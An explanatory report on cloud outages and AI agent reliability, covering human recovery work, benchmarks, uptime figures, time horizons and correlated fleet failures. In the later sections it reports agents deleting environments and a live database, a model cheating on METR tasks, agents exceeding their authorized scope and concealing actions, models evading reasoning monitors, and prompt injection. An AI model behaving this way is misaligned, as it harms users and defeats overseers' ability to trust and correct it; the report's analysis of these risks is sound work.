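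Microsoft's monitoring raised an alert 14 minutes after customers first had trouble. Over the next five hours, engineers added servers, processing power and memory, but the problem continued. Then they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database, and the service recovered within 18 minutes. They traced the extra traffic to the update only afterward. Here people contributed the judgment that a protective mechanism was causing the damage, as AWS's engineers had when they switched off the load balancer's failover.

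The outage the next day had both kinds of recovery. A batch of postponed updates restarted many network gateways at once and overwhelmed the control plane that supplies their settings. Some gateways lost their connections, tried for about 30 minutes to fetch new settings, and then loaded their last good stored copy without an engineer's help.

The control plane did not recover by itself. Engineers paused the updates, tried moving traffic, which gave only temporary relief, and then found an earlier change that had made each request slower to process. Rolling back that change ended the outage almost six hours after it began. Stored settings could restore the gateways because somebody had anticipated that failure, but nobody had prepared for slow processing combined with a surge of restarts.

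People also choose what to give up. Pausing the updates delayed routine maintenance to protect connections, and AWS limited customers' requests in October 2025 to let its systems catch up. Software can apply such limits, but people must decide beforehand which customers or functions matter less, and an unfamiliar outage may require a choice nobody considered.

### Why "human error" is a loose category

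There is also a good case that people cause many of the outages. Donnellan and colleagues report that 92% of 220 respondents to Uptime's 2026 survey rated human error as at least a minor contributor to their significant outages, with answers split about evenly between minor, moderate and major. Business Insurance reports that Parametrix attributes 50.8% of critical cloud events in 2025 to human error and 29.6% to power. Gunawi and colleagues, however, attribute only 4% of known causes to human error.

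These figures differ mostly because the studies use different counting rules. Gunawi and colleagues blamed a person only if a report explicitly did so. They counted a vague "configuration problem" under configuration, which made up 10% of known causes, and failed upgrades made up another 16%. Adding both to the human-error share gives 30%, although software bugs caused some of the failed upgrades. Uptime's survey counts any human contribution, however small, and Donnellan and colleagues treat human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause.

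One outage on Uptime's list shows how hard it can be to classify causes. A procedural error during maintenance shut down the cooling at a CyrusOne data center in late 2025 and disrupted financial trading for 11 hours. Uptime lists the cause as a cooling failure, but another analyst could fairly have called it human error.

Parametrix's share also varies a lot from year to year. It was 53% in 2023, according to Mixides (2025), and Parametrix reported 68% for 2024. With fewer than 50 events a year, chance alone could move the share by about seven percentage points in either direction. No whole number of events out of 45 gives the 2025 figure of 50.8%. That figure may be a share of downtime hours, or it may be a mistake, since the same article gives 50.8% as North America's share of events.

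Dogga, Bansal and colleagues analyzed more than 2,000 Azure incidents and concluded that a single root cause can't capture everything that contributed to an incident. In the West US outage, for example, an engineer could blame the defect that expanded the repair, the people who designed the safety check, or whoever made the rollback system depend on the network it was meant to restore. People made all of those design decisions, so nearly every outage involves human error if the term is defined broadly.

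The 92% is therefore a poor guide to how many outages would disappear if nobody operated the service. People would still write the software, and automation can introduce mistakes of its own. Gunawi and colleagues cite an upgrade script that accidentally reinstalled machines holding live data, and Cloudflare's outage of February 2026 came from a task that engineers wrote to replace risky manual work.

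Even so, AI would probably eliminate some errors. In Uptime's survey, the most common form of human error was staff failing to follow procedures, which 59% of respondents mentioned. Software can also skip a step, but not because it is tired or in a hurry. People plausibly contribute to most outages and also end most of the severe ones, and a count of their errors leaves out the outages they end.

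### A break-even model

A simple model can show how these two effects trade off. Suppose a service has ten incidents a year. Nine clear without human action in five minutes each, and one lasts four hours because people have to repair it. The service is down for 45 + 240 = 285 minutes that year, so its availability is 99.95%.

Suppose that without people the hard incident lasts a week, until some outside event ends it. The service then loses 45 + 10,080 = 10,125 minutes, and availability falls to about 98.1%. If removing people also halves the number of incidents of both kinds, the average loss is about 5,060 minutes a year and availability is 99.0%, still far worse than with people.

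Now let f be the fraction of incidents that remain without people, and T the number of minutes that a hard incident lasts when nobody helps. The two arrangements break even when

f × (45 + T) = 285

With half the incidents gone, T is 525 minutes, so unaided recovery must take less than about nine hours.

| Incidents that disappear without people | Longest unaided recovery that breaks even |
| --- | --- |
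| None | 4 hours |
| 25% | 5 hours 35 minutes |
| 50% | 8 hours 45 minutes |
| 75% | 18 hours 15 minutes |
| 90% | 46 hours 45 minutes |
| 97% | About a week |

The inputs are invented, and the Microsoft platform's record suggests that the assumed share of hard incidents, one in ten, may be too low for severe incidents. If four in ten need people, availability is 99.81% if people handle them and 92.3% if each one lasts a week. The break-even time barely changes, at about eight hours if half the incidents are eliminated.

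A more important assumption is that removing people eliminates hard and easy incidents in equal proportion. If the five incidents that disappear are instead all easy ones, such as typing mistakes that software would have reversed in minutes, the service saves only 25 minutes a year, and unaided recovery has to take less than 4 hours 25 minutes. Whether removing people improves reliability therefore depends mainly on whether it prevents the incidents that are hard to repair, which none of the surveys measures.

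### How well AI diagnoses and repairs outages

An AI system that could make the hard repairs would change the model, because "no people" would no longer mean waiting a week. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify causes and repairs, using 950 public incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and the workplace software company Atlassian. Each language model received an incident's title and a short summary, from which the researchers had removed any sentence that gave away the answer, and had to state the cause and the repair.

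The researchers first scored the answers by how closely they resembled the published ones, which proved misleading. In one incident from July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, and engineers disabled attachments while they reversed it. A model attributed the failure to "the backend service, API, or database" and proposed finding the cause and fixing it. Its answer scored well because its wording about file uploads matched the published answer.

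Tran and colleagues therefore checked three models' answers by hand, on 25 incidents from each of the five sources. The models identified 26.4% of causes and 25.9% of repairs correctly. Most of the correct answers were vague, and only about 2% matched the published account precisely. The models declined to answer in only 22 of 750 cases, which matters if an agent can act on its answers, because a wrong repair can cause a second outage.

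These scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The hand-checked models were GPT-4.1 and two open models, and much stronger models have since overtaken all three. They also had only two sentences of description to work from, with no logs and no way to run a test. An experienced engineer might do badly with so little information, but the study has no human baseline.

Other benchmarks give AI more of the information and access an engineer would have. OpenRCA supplies the logs and measurements that systems recorded during real failures. ITBench and AIOpsLab let an agent work on a running test system where researchers have planted faults. In the first results, from early 2025, the best model found about 11% of the causes in OpenRCA, and agents resolved fewer than 15% of ITBench's outage scenarios. Those models are also long out of date, so the scores are useful only as a baseline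 for measuring progress.

Even if a stronger model scored high on benchmarks of planted faults, the score would be weaker evidence of how it would handle outages like the three at Azure. A benchmark needs a known answer, so it consists of faults that somebody has already understood. The Azure outages were hard because the familiar remedies failed or the evidence was misleading.

Suppose, in the break-even model, that an unsupervised agent repairs some of the hard incidents in 30 minutes, far faster than people, while the ones it can't repair last a week. To match the people it replaces, it has to repair about 98% of the hard incidents if the number of incidents stays the same, or about 95% if the number halves. An agent that repaired 90%, which would look excellent on a benchmark, would give 99.79% availability, compared with 99.95% with people. Speed makes little difference, because a few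 unrepaired incidents account for nearly all the downtime.

An AI system that assists an engineer can be much less reliable and still be useful, because a wrong suggestion wastes some of the engineer's time while a right one may save hours. Wang and colleagues describe a Microsoft study in which more than 70% of on-call engineers rated the suggestions of early GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models at least three out of five for usefulness. Such tools made it easier to sort and investigate incidents on the AI-serving platform, but Ranganathan and colleagues found that people still had to make the decisions in most cases.

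A repair agent also has to keep working during the outage. The September 29 failure in Sweden disrupted customers' access to AI models hosted there. An agent that relied on those models could have been unable to work, as the West US rollback system was, even if it had scored well on benchmarks.

### Outages attributed to AI agents

AI agents have also been blamed for causing outages. The best-known cloud case involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

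Amazon disputed that account. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It also described the event as very limited, affecting one region of one service that customers use to track their spending.

Both explanations can be correct. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and so would a better decision by the agent. An analyst who allows only one root cause has to pick between "human error" and "AI error", and the company that sells the agent has an interest in "human error". If companies record every agent mistake as a permissions mistake by the person who deployed it, future statistics will make it appear that agents cause almost no outages.

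Replit's assistant deleted a live database, which raises the same problem. Neither incident shows whether agents cause outages more often than engineers do, and Amazon's comparison with manual changes would need a count of safe changes, which nobody has published.

### Skills that fade

Letting AI handle most incidents and keeping people for the rest has a drawback that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators. The operators lose their skills through lack of practice, then have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they need those skills most. Bainbridge also pointed out that people are bad at monitoring a system that almost never fails.

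Two cloud outages offer some evidence that recovery is slower when people face a situation they haven't practiced. Gunawi and colleagues cite a 2010 Google outage that lasted longer because on-call staff weren't trained for that type of power failure. In October 2025, AWS's engineers had no established procedure for the lease collapse. Neither outage shows that automation had eroded anyone's skills.

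How much practice engineers lose when AI handles incidents probably depends on the size of the company. A hyperscale provider has enough incidents to keep some engineers in practice even if software handles most of them, as Azure's two long outages on consecutive days suggest. If a small company's service has one hard incident a year and an AI agent repairs nine out of ten of them, its staff will face one about every ten years, and the person who handled the last one may have left.

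People who are out of practice can still be worth keeping for repairs. Suppose the agent repairs nine out of ten hard incidents in 30 minutes each and people handle the tenth. They could take up to about 35 hours on it, almost nine times as long as before, without the service having more downtime than when people handled every hard incident. This assumes that they can repair it at all, which Bainbridge's argument puts in doubt. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

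## How AI agents fail compared with cloud services

Most AI agents depend on a language model that runs in another company's data center. If the model stops responding, the agent stops too, much as a website goes down when its cloud provider does. The agent can also do the wrong thing even when the model is responding. Providers publish uptime figures every day, but evidence about wrong actions comes from benchmarks, companies' own safety tests and scattered incident reports.

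### Whether the AI service responds

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of outages at AI services. It covers the outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI posted on their status pages up to August 2024. ChatGPT averaged 99.66% availability and Anthropic's Claude 99.84%. The APIs through which agents and other software use the models averaged 99.82% at OpenAI and 99.92% at Anthropic. The median incident took about an hour to resolve, but 6% to 8% of incidents lasted more than a day.

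Those averages depend on OpenAI's rule of counting each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 minutes of downtime. ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of outage in 565 days, about two thirds of them partial. If every minute counted in full, its downtime would nearly double and its availability would be 99.36%. A partial outage cuts off some users completely and leaves the others unaffected, so neither availability figure matches what many users experienced.

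More recent figures come from the status pages of OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026), and from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, which lists OpenAI's uptime as of September 4.

| Service | Earlier in 2026 | Most recent | Time lost in the most recent 90 days (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's APIs | 99.99% (December to March) | 99.94% (to September 4) | 1 h 18 min |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% (December to March) | 99.64% (to September 4) | 7 h 47 min |
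| Anthropic's API | 99.17% (to June 10) | 99.46% (to August 26) | 11 h 40 min |
| Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot | 98.82% (to June 10) | 99.36% (to August 26) | 13 h 49 min |

These percentages leave out some failures. OpenAI logged an incident on September 3 that affected four components of Codex, its coding agent, for almost two hours. Codex's error rates also rose on July 25, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). Yet OpenAI reported 100% uptime for Codex over the 90 days to September 4, so it evidently doesn't always count higher error rates as downtime.

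Anthropic's figures leave out a much longer interruption. Barua notes that Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for 18 days and 19 hours from June 13 to comply with an export control directive. The suspension fell entirely within the 90 days for which Anthropic reported 99.46%. An agent that could use only one of those models would have been available at most 79% of that time.

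Counting incidents exaggerates how unreliable a service is. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows that OpenAI had at least one open incident during 58% of the hours in July. But the list includes minor problems such as declined payments on certain business Mastercards, which took almost four days to resolve in November. OpenAI posted 43 incidents in October, while Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) shows nine for Claude.ai, even though Claude.ai had lower uptime in the most recent figures.

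The AI services compared here range from about as reliable as a cloud region to several times worse, though the measures differ too much for a ranking. By the estimates above, a customer in a single cloud region loses about 3 to 14 hours a year to long outages. At their most recent rates, OpenAI's APIs would lose about five hours a year and Anthropic's about 47. IsDown, which sells outage monitoring, counted about two hours of incidents at the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2025, which gives 99.73% availability for the month if each one stopped the service completely.

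AI services also seem to fail for reasons familiar from other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services.

A short outage can matter more to an agent than to a person using a chatbot, who can wait and ask again. Incidents at OpenAI's API came 5.6 days apart on average in Chu and colleagues' data. If they arrived at random, the chance of a new incident starting while an agent worked was about 6% for an eight-hour task and 0.7% for a one-hour task. The risk was higher during working hours, when incidents peaked. Unless an interrupted agent has saved its progress, it has to start over, possibly after it has already changed something.

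For almost ten hours on November 11 and 12, 2026, OpenAI's customers could not start new runs of its workplace agents. On November 13, Anthropic reported that scheduled tasks were running more than two hours late and that its system had skipped some. A skipped task can go unnoticed by its owner, since a nightly job that never starts may not send an error message.

### Whether the agent does the right thing

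Rabanser and colleagues designed their tests to measure more than the average success rate. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each model did every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats and with tool failures injected at a rate of 20%.

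To score consistency, they took the share of successful runs on each task, p, and calculated

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Every model's average score across tasks was modest, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a problem.

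Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose a lot. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Cloud services have no similar weakness, because programs write database requests in a fixed syntax.

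The models also rated their own confidence after each task. Their average confidence has moved closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA, some of the newest models' ratings were worse than older models' at separating successes from failures. An agent without human fallback needs that ability because it has to stop on the particular task it is about to get wrong.

The results are limited because Rabanser and colleagues used one software setup per benchmark and had another AI model judge the safety violations. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, have also come out since. The slow trend may not continue, but it covers two years in which models improved very quickly by most other measures.

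### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures reliability by the length of task a model can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model six times per task and fits a curve to the results.

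For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum commenter tdko. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. By rough extrapolation, the curve through GPT-5's two points reaches 90% at about nine minutes and 99% at about 30 seconds. So although GPT-5 succeeded at two-hour tasks half the time, it may have been 99% reliable only on tasks that take an expert less than a minute. Nobody has tested that end of the curve, and the estimate could be wrong by a large factor.

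GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can therefore help with only about a third of these tasks. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognize a correct result, GPT-5 would have succeeded on about 67% of them.

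METR's tests can no longer measure the strongest models well. METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. Its range for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was even less certain, because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if cheated runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Someone who wants the work done would count a cheated run as a failure, so 11.3 hours is the most relevant figure.

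That is about five times GPT-5's horizon after less than 11 months, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. On the extrapolation above, GPT-5's 99% horizon would need about eight doublings to reach 2 hours 17 minutes. At this pace, that would take about three years, until the second half of 2028. This is a guess based on two uncertain numbers, but it suggests that high reliability on long tasks may arrive years after 50% reliability.

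### When agents cheat or exceed their instructions

An agent's cheating can go unnoticed because the result may look like finished work. NIST, the US standards agency, searched older benchmark transcripts for cheating, such as agents finding information the test did not mean them to have. People confirmed each case the search tool flagged, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others, so the counts are closer to minimums.

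Improvement can be very fast when a company works on a specific problem. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports rates of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The behavior may still occur outside this test, but no cloud provider has cut its outages that much from one generation of software to the next.

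There is little data on agent failures outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both exceeding the assigned scope and some deception. Like the other accounts of agent failures, the list doesn't include the total number of tasks, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it.

### Failures that raise no alarm

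When a cloud's servers stop responding, customers complain and alarms go off. An agent can refund the wrong amount while still responding to every request, and the status page of the service it runs on can show 100% uptime for that day.

A gradual loss of quality is even harder to notice. Suppose a model update lowers an agent's success rate on a company's tasks from 90% to 85%, which means 50% more failures. With a standard statistical test, the company would need to score about 690 tasks from before the update and 690 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A company that doesn't score its agent's work can't make this comparison.

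An agent may also hide what it did, so an operator who relies on the agent's own account could miss it. In its list of incidents, METR defines deception as the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts might catch some of this, but OpenAI found in tests that Astra models could evade such monitors when researchers told them to. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

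Cloud services sometimes fail silently too. In November 2025, Cloudflare's older traffic software stayed up but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's engineers could work out the correct scores because the software had a defined job. It is much harder to work out what an agent's summary of a long document should have included.

### How small error rates add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the job, it completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a ten-step job about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

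| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of steps in a job lowers its reliability by one nine. An agent therefore needs five nines (99.999%) of reliability per step to complete 1,000-step jobs correctly 99% of the time.

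The calculation underestimates the reliability of an agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes. If the agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, its effective rate is 99.9%, and it finishes a 100-step job about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Such corrections probably explain much of how models complete long programming tasks, where a failed test often reveals a mistake. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of reliability on jobs where nothing reveals mistakes.

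Errors also add up across large numbers of agents, even when each job is short. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and one action in 100,000 is wrong. These agents have five nines of accuracy, but together they take 10 million actions and make about 100 errors a day. If one error in a hundred does serious and permanent harm, that happens about once a day.

A cloud service with the same success rate would be excellent, because the customer's software would repeat the 100 failed requests. The agents' 100 wrong actions aren't flagged, so staff would have to look for them. If staff checked a random 1% of the day's actions, they would read 100,000 and find one error on average. If the agents flagged their own errors and each took ten minutes to fix, all 100 would take about 17 hours, or a day's work for two or three people.

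These totals are averages, so they would stay the same if the agents all made their mistakes on the same day, but the damage might then be much harder to repair.

### Whether cloud reliability is a ceiling for agents

Cloud availability is roughly a practical ceiling on an agent's availability. An agent needs its AI service and every system it works with, and their availabilities multiply if they fail independently. With an AI service at 99.46%, a cloud region at 99.9% and an email service at 99.95%, the agent can work at most 99.3% of the time. When Microsoft 365 failed in November 2026, Claude's tools for reading and sending mail through it returned errors for more than 24 hours. A second AI provider could improve on the 99.46% if the two providers fail separately, but the agent's owner would have to pay for it.

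Cloud reliability is limited by what customers will pay for, not by physics. Most don't want to spend many times more for another nine. Airlines and their regulators accept much higher costs, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Each cloud provider has recently had a provider-wide outage about once every two years, or once in 17,500 hours, which is about 57,000 times the FAA's target rate. This ratio reflects what people demand more than what they achieve, because a crash is far worse than an outage and the FAA's number is a target, not a measurement.

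Agents can't easily copy how aviation pursues that target, however. The FAA requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same behavior. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' deliberate randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it and still got different results from identical runs, partly because the arithmetic on shared servers varies slightly with the load. Flight software also has a narrow, fixed job. A company could gain some of aviation's reliability by narrowing what an agent may do, but at some point an ordinary program would do the job better.

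The fall from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's test and METR's lengthening horizons are good reasons not to treat any current error rate as a limit. But Rabanser and colleagues measured small and uneven gains, which is a reason not to expect every kind of error to fall together.

Users also give models longer and harder jobs as the models improve. If the jobs grow as quickly as the models' time horizons, the share that fails won't change, and reliability will improve only for users who keep giving newer models the older models' work. Google similarly forgoes extra reliability when it treats an availability target as a maximum and declines to pay for more.

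### Which view holds for which tasks

The cloud industry can build dependable services from undependable parts because it can specify what correct behavior is. For example, a storage system keeps several copies of a file, and software can detect a damaged copy because the correct contents are known exactly. Many agent tasks have no such definition of a right answer.

Even benchmark designers struggle to define what counts as success. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. METR finds that agents do substantially worse when its researchers judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, which suggests that the tests miss things that matter to people.

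The other big difference is whether someone can undo the damage, which depends more on the system than on who made the mistake. Barua describes a repair job at GitHub in 2026 that ran without its safety settings and deleted about 1.8 billion records, roughly half of a search index. Pull requests (proposed code changes) went missing from search results, but users could still open and merge them. An AI agent that made the same mistake would have done the same limited damage, and an engineer who deleted the only copy of a database would have done as much harm as Replit's assistant.

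Putting the two differences together gives four kinds of task:

| Task | Example | Which view of the cloud record holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software can check the result, and people can undo it | Fixing a bug in a program with thorough tests | Unreliable models can give reliable results |
| Software can check the action beforehand, but nobody can undo it | Paying an invoice whose amount and recipient are on file | The same, if the check comes first and is itself reliable |
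| Nobody can check it cheaply, but people can undo it | Sorting customers' complaints by urgency | Clouds are a partial guide to recovery, but not to error rates |
| Nobody can check it cheaply or undo it | Giving medical advice that the patient acts on at once | Clouds are a poor comparison |

When software can check an agent's work, failed attempts mostly just take extra time. If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, five tries leave a failure rate of 0.03%. That is too optimistic, because METR's results for GPT-5 show that about a third of the longer tasks would have failed however many times it tried. But the check lets the agent report those jobs as unfinished instead of returning wrong results, much as a cloud service returns an error message. Pan and colleagues would count such an agent as reliable.

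The check has to measure what the user wants, though. METR scores its tasks automatically, and GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to score well without doing the work. For payments, the check must also come before the action. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in τ-bench for all the models, although ordinary software can often calculate the right amount.

When people can undo an agent's mistakes but can't easily check its results, the important quantity is how long a mistake goes unnoticed. As with availability, halving that time helps as much as halving the error rate. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and misfiles 1% of them. If staff find each mistake after ten days, about 100 complaints are misfiled at any time, but if they find it after one day, only ten are. A company can't estimate its agent's error rate from cloud incident histories, because misfiled complaints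 are harder to notice than outages.

For tasks that nobody can check or undo, an average success rate is the wrong measure. An agent that gives 10 million pieces of medical advice a day with 99.999% reliability makes 100 mistakes a day, and restarting it doesn't help the patients who received the bad advice. The FAA's approach is a closer model than a cloud provider's because it starts from the worst outcome and limits how often that may happen. None of the agent measurements could show that a model meets such a limit. The tests by METR and by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton are too small to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in a billion.

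## When many AI agents fail together

An owner can't tell from an agent's average error rate whether a large fleet's mistakes will come a few at a time or all on the same day.

### Two companies with the same average

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, and a person has to repair whatever a failed agent did. On average, one agent fails a day.

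If the agents fail independently, the company has no failures on 37% of days and one on another 37%. Ten or more failures on the same day would happen about once in 25,000 years. One employee could handle the repairs in a small part of the working week.

Now suppose one shared trigger causes every failure. All 10,000 agents fail on the same day, about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. The average is still one failure a day, but an employee who can repair ten agents' work in a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to repair it all.

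| | Failures independent | 5% of failures share one trigger | All failures share one trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 39% | 99.99% |
| Ten or more agents fail on one day | Once in 25,000 years | Once in about 550 years | Once in 27 years |
| Chance of a first year without such a day | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 96% |

The middle column applies the beta-factor model with β at 5%, which gives a single company one disaster in 550 years. If 500 companies ran fleets like this, each with its own trigger, one of them would have a disaster about once a year. If all 500 used the same AI model and shared the trigger, all 5 million agents would fail on the same day.

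A company whose agents all share a failure trigger has a 96% chance of no failures in its first year. Such a year looks better than the record of a company whose agents fail independently and have one small failure a day.

### How agents come to share a failure

Agents can share a failure in several ways, and each has a counterpart in the cloud outages described earlier.

| What the agents share | What happens | Cloud counterpart | Where the comparison breaks down |
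| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior | The same unusual input produces the same mistake in every copy | Google's quota software, which crashed in every region on the same blank fields | A crash is visible, but a wrong answer may not be |
| A provider | All the agents stop when the service stops | Provider-wide outages at Google and Azure | Close match |
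| An update | Every agent's behavior changes within hours or days | The bad configuration that Azure Front Door sent worldwide | The agents keep running, so there may be nothing to trigger an alarm |
| A poisoned or misleading input | Many agents act on the same false information | The oversized bot file that crashed Cloudflare's servers | An attacker can write the input on purpose |
| Each other's output | One agent's mistake becomes another's evidence | The cascade in Microsoft's email gateway | Servers pass on load, while agents pass on errors |

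*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for companies from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, describes most of these. It gives a hypothetical example of five fraud-detection agents built on one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the model always misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Agreement is normally a sign that an answer is right, but it can be falsely reassuring when the agents share weights.

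Something close to a fleet-wide failure has already happened. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

A provider can also take a model away, as when Anthropic suspended two models for almost 19 days in 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says insurers also worry about planned retirements, because many businesses then switch models at the same time and all take on new, untested risks. It adds that having several model families from one provider helps, because they usually fail in different ways. This helps less if the families share other parts, as when a single safety filter disrupted every version of Google's Gemini.

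Agents at every provider share some causes of failure. The insurance analysis lists poisoned training data, attacks that work on nearly any model, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that most agent developers use to connect agents to tools. It also lists contagious prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that an attacker hides in a web page or email to instruct any agent that reads it, and a contagious one makes the agent pass the text on.

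*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves, within its mathematical model, that when all the agents in a fleet run on one AI model, adding more agents does not dilute a shock that hits all of them. It also proves that the expected irreversible harm has a minimum that depends neither on the size of the fleet nor on controls that detect harm after it happens.

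### The effective number of independent agents

Statisticians who run surveys have a way to measure how much such links matter. If a pollster interviews 1,000 people in 20 villages and neighbors tend to agree, the interviews contain less information than 1,000 interviews with people chosen at random across the country. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a correction for this, which also works for agents:

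Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of agents and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's result has variance v, the average of N results has variance v/N when the results are independent and v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N when every pair has correlation r. The effective number is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance as the average of the N correlated agents.

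With r at 0.05, 10,000 agents count as 10,000 ÷ 500.95, or about 20, independent agents. Adding another 10,000 would barely change this number, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is 20 here.

| Correlation r | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | 10,000 agents count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
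| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.001 between agents' failures reduces the effective number of independent agents by about 1% in a team of ten and by about 91% in a fleet of 10,000. A pilot with ten agents could hardly detect a correlation that small, so a company may discover it only after expanding.

A correlation of 0.05 between agents' failures is strong when failures are rare. If each agent fails on 1 day in 10,000, then on a day when one agent fails, any other has about a 5% chance of failing too, which is 500 times its usual risk. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, about 500 others would fail with it on average.

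However, the effective number doesn't reveal how bad the worst day will be. Here are two fleets of 10,000 agents, each agent again failing on 1 day in 10,000:

- One fleet consists of 20 blocks of 500 agents. The agents in a block always fail together, and the blocks are independent. Some block fails about every 500 days, and a day on which the whole fleet fails practically never comes.
- In the other fleet, the agents are independent on 95% of days. On the other 5%, whatever happens to one happens to all. The whole fleet fails about once in 550 years.

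In both fleets, the average correlation between two agents is 0.05 and the effective number of independent agents is 20. But one company should prepare to repair 500 agents' work every year or two, and the other for a very rare catastrophe.

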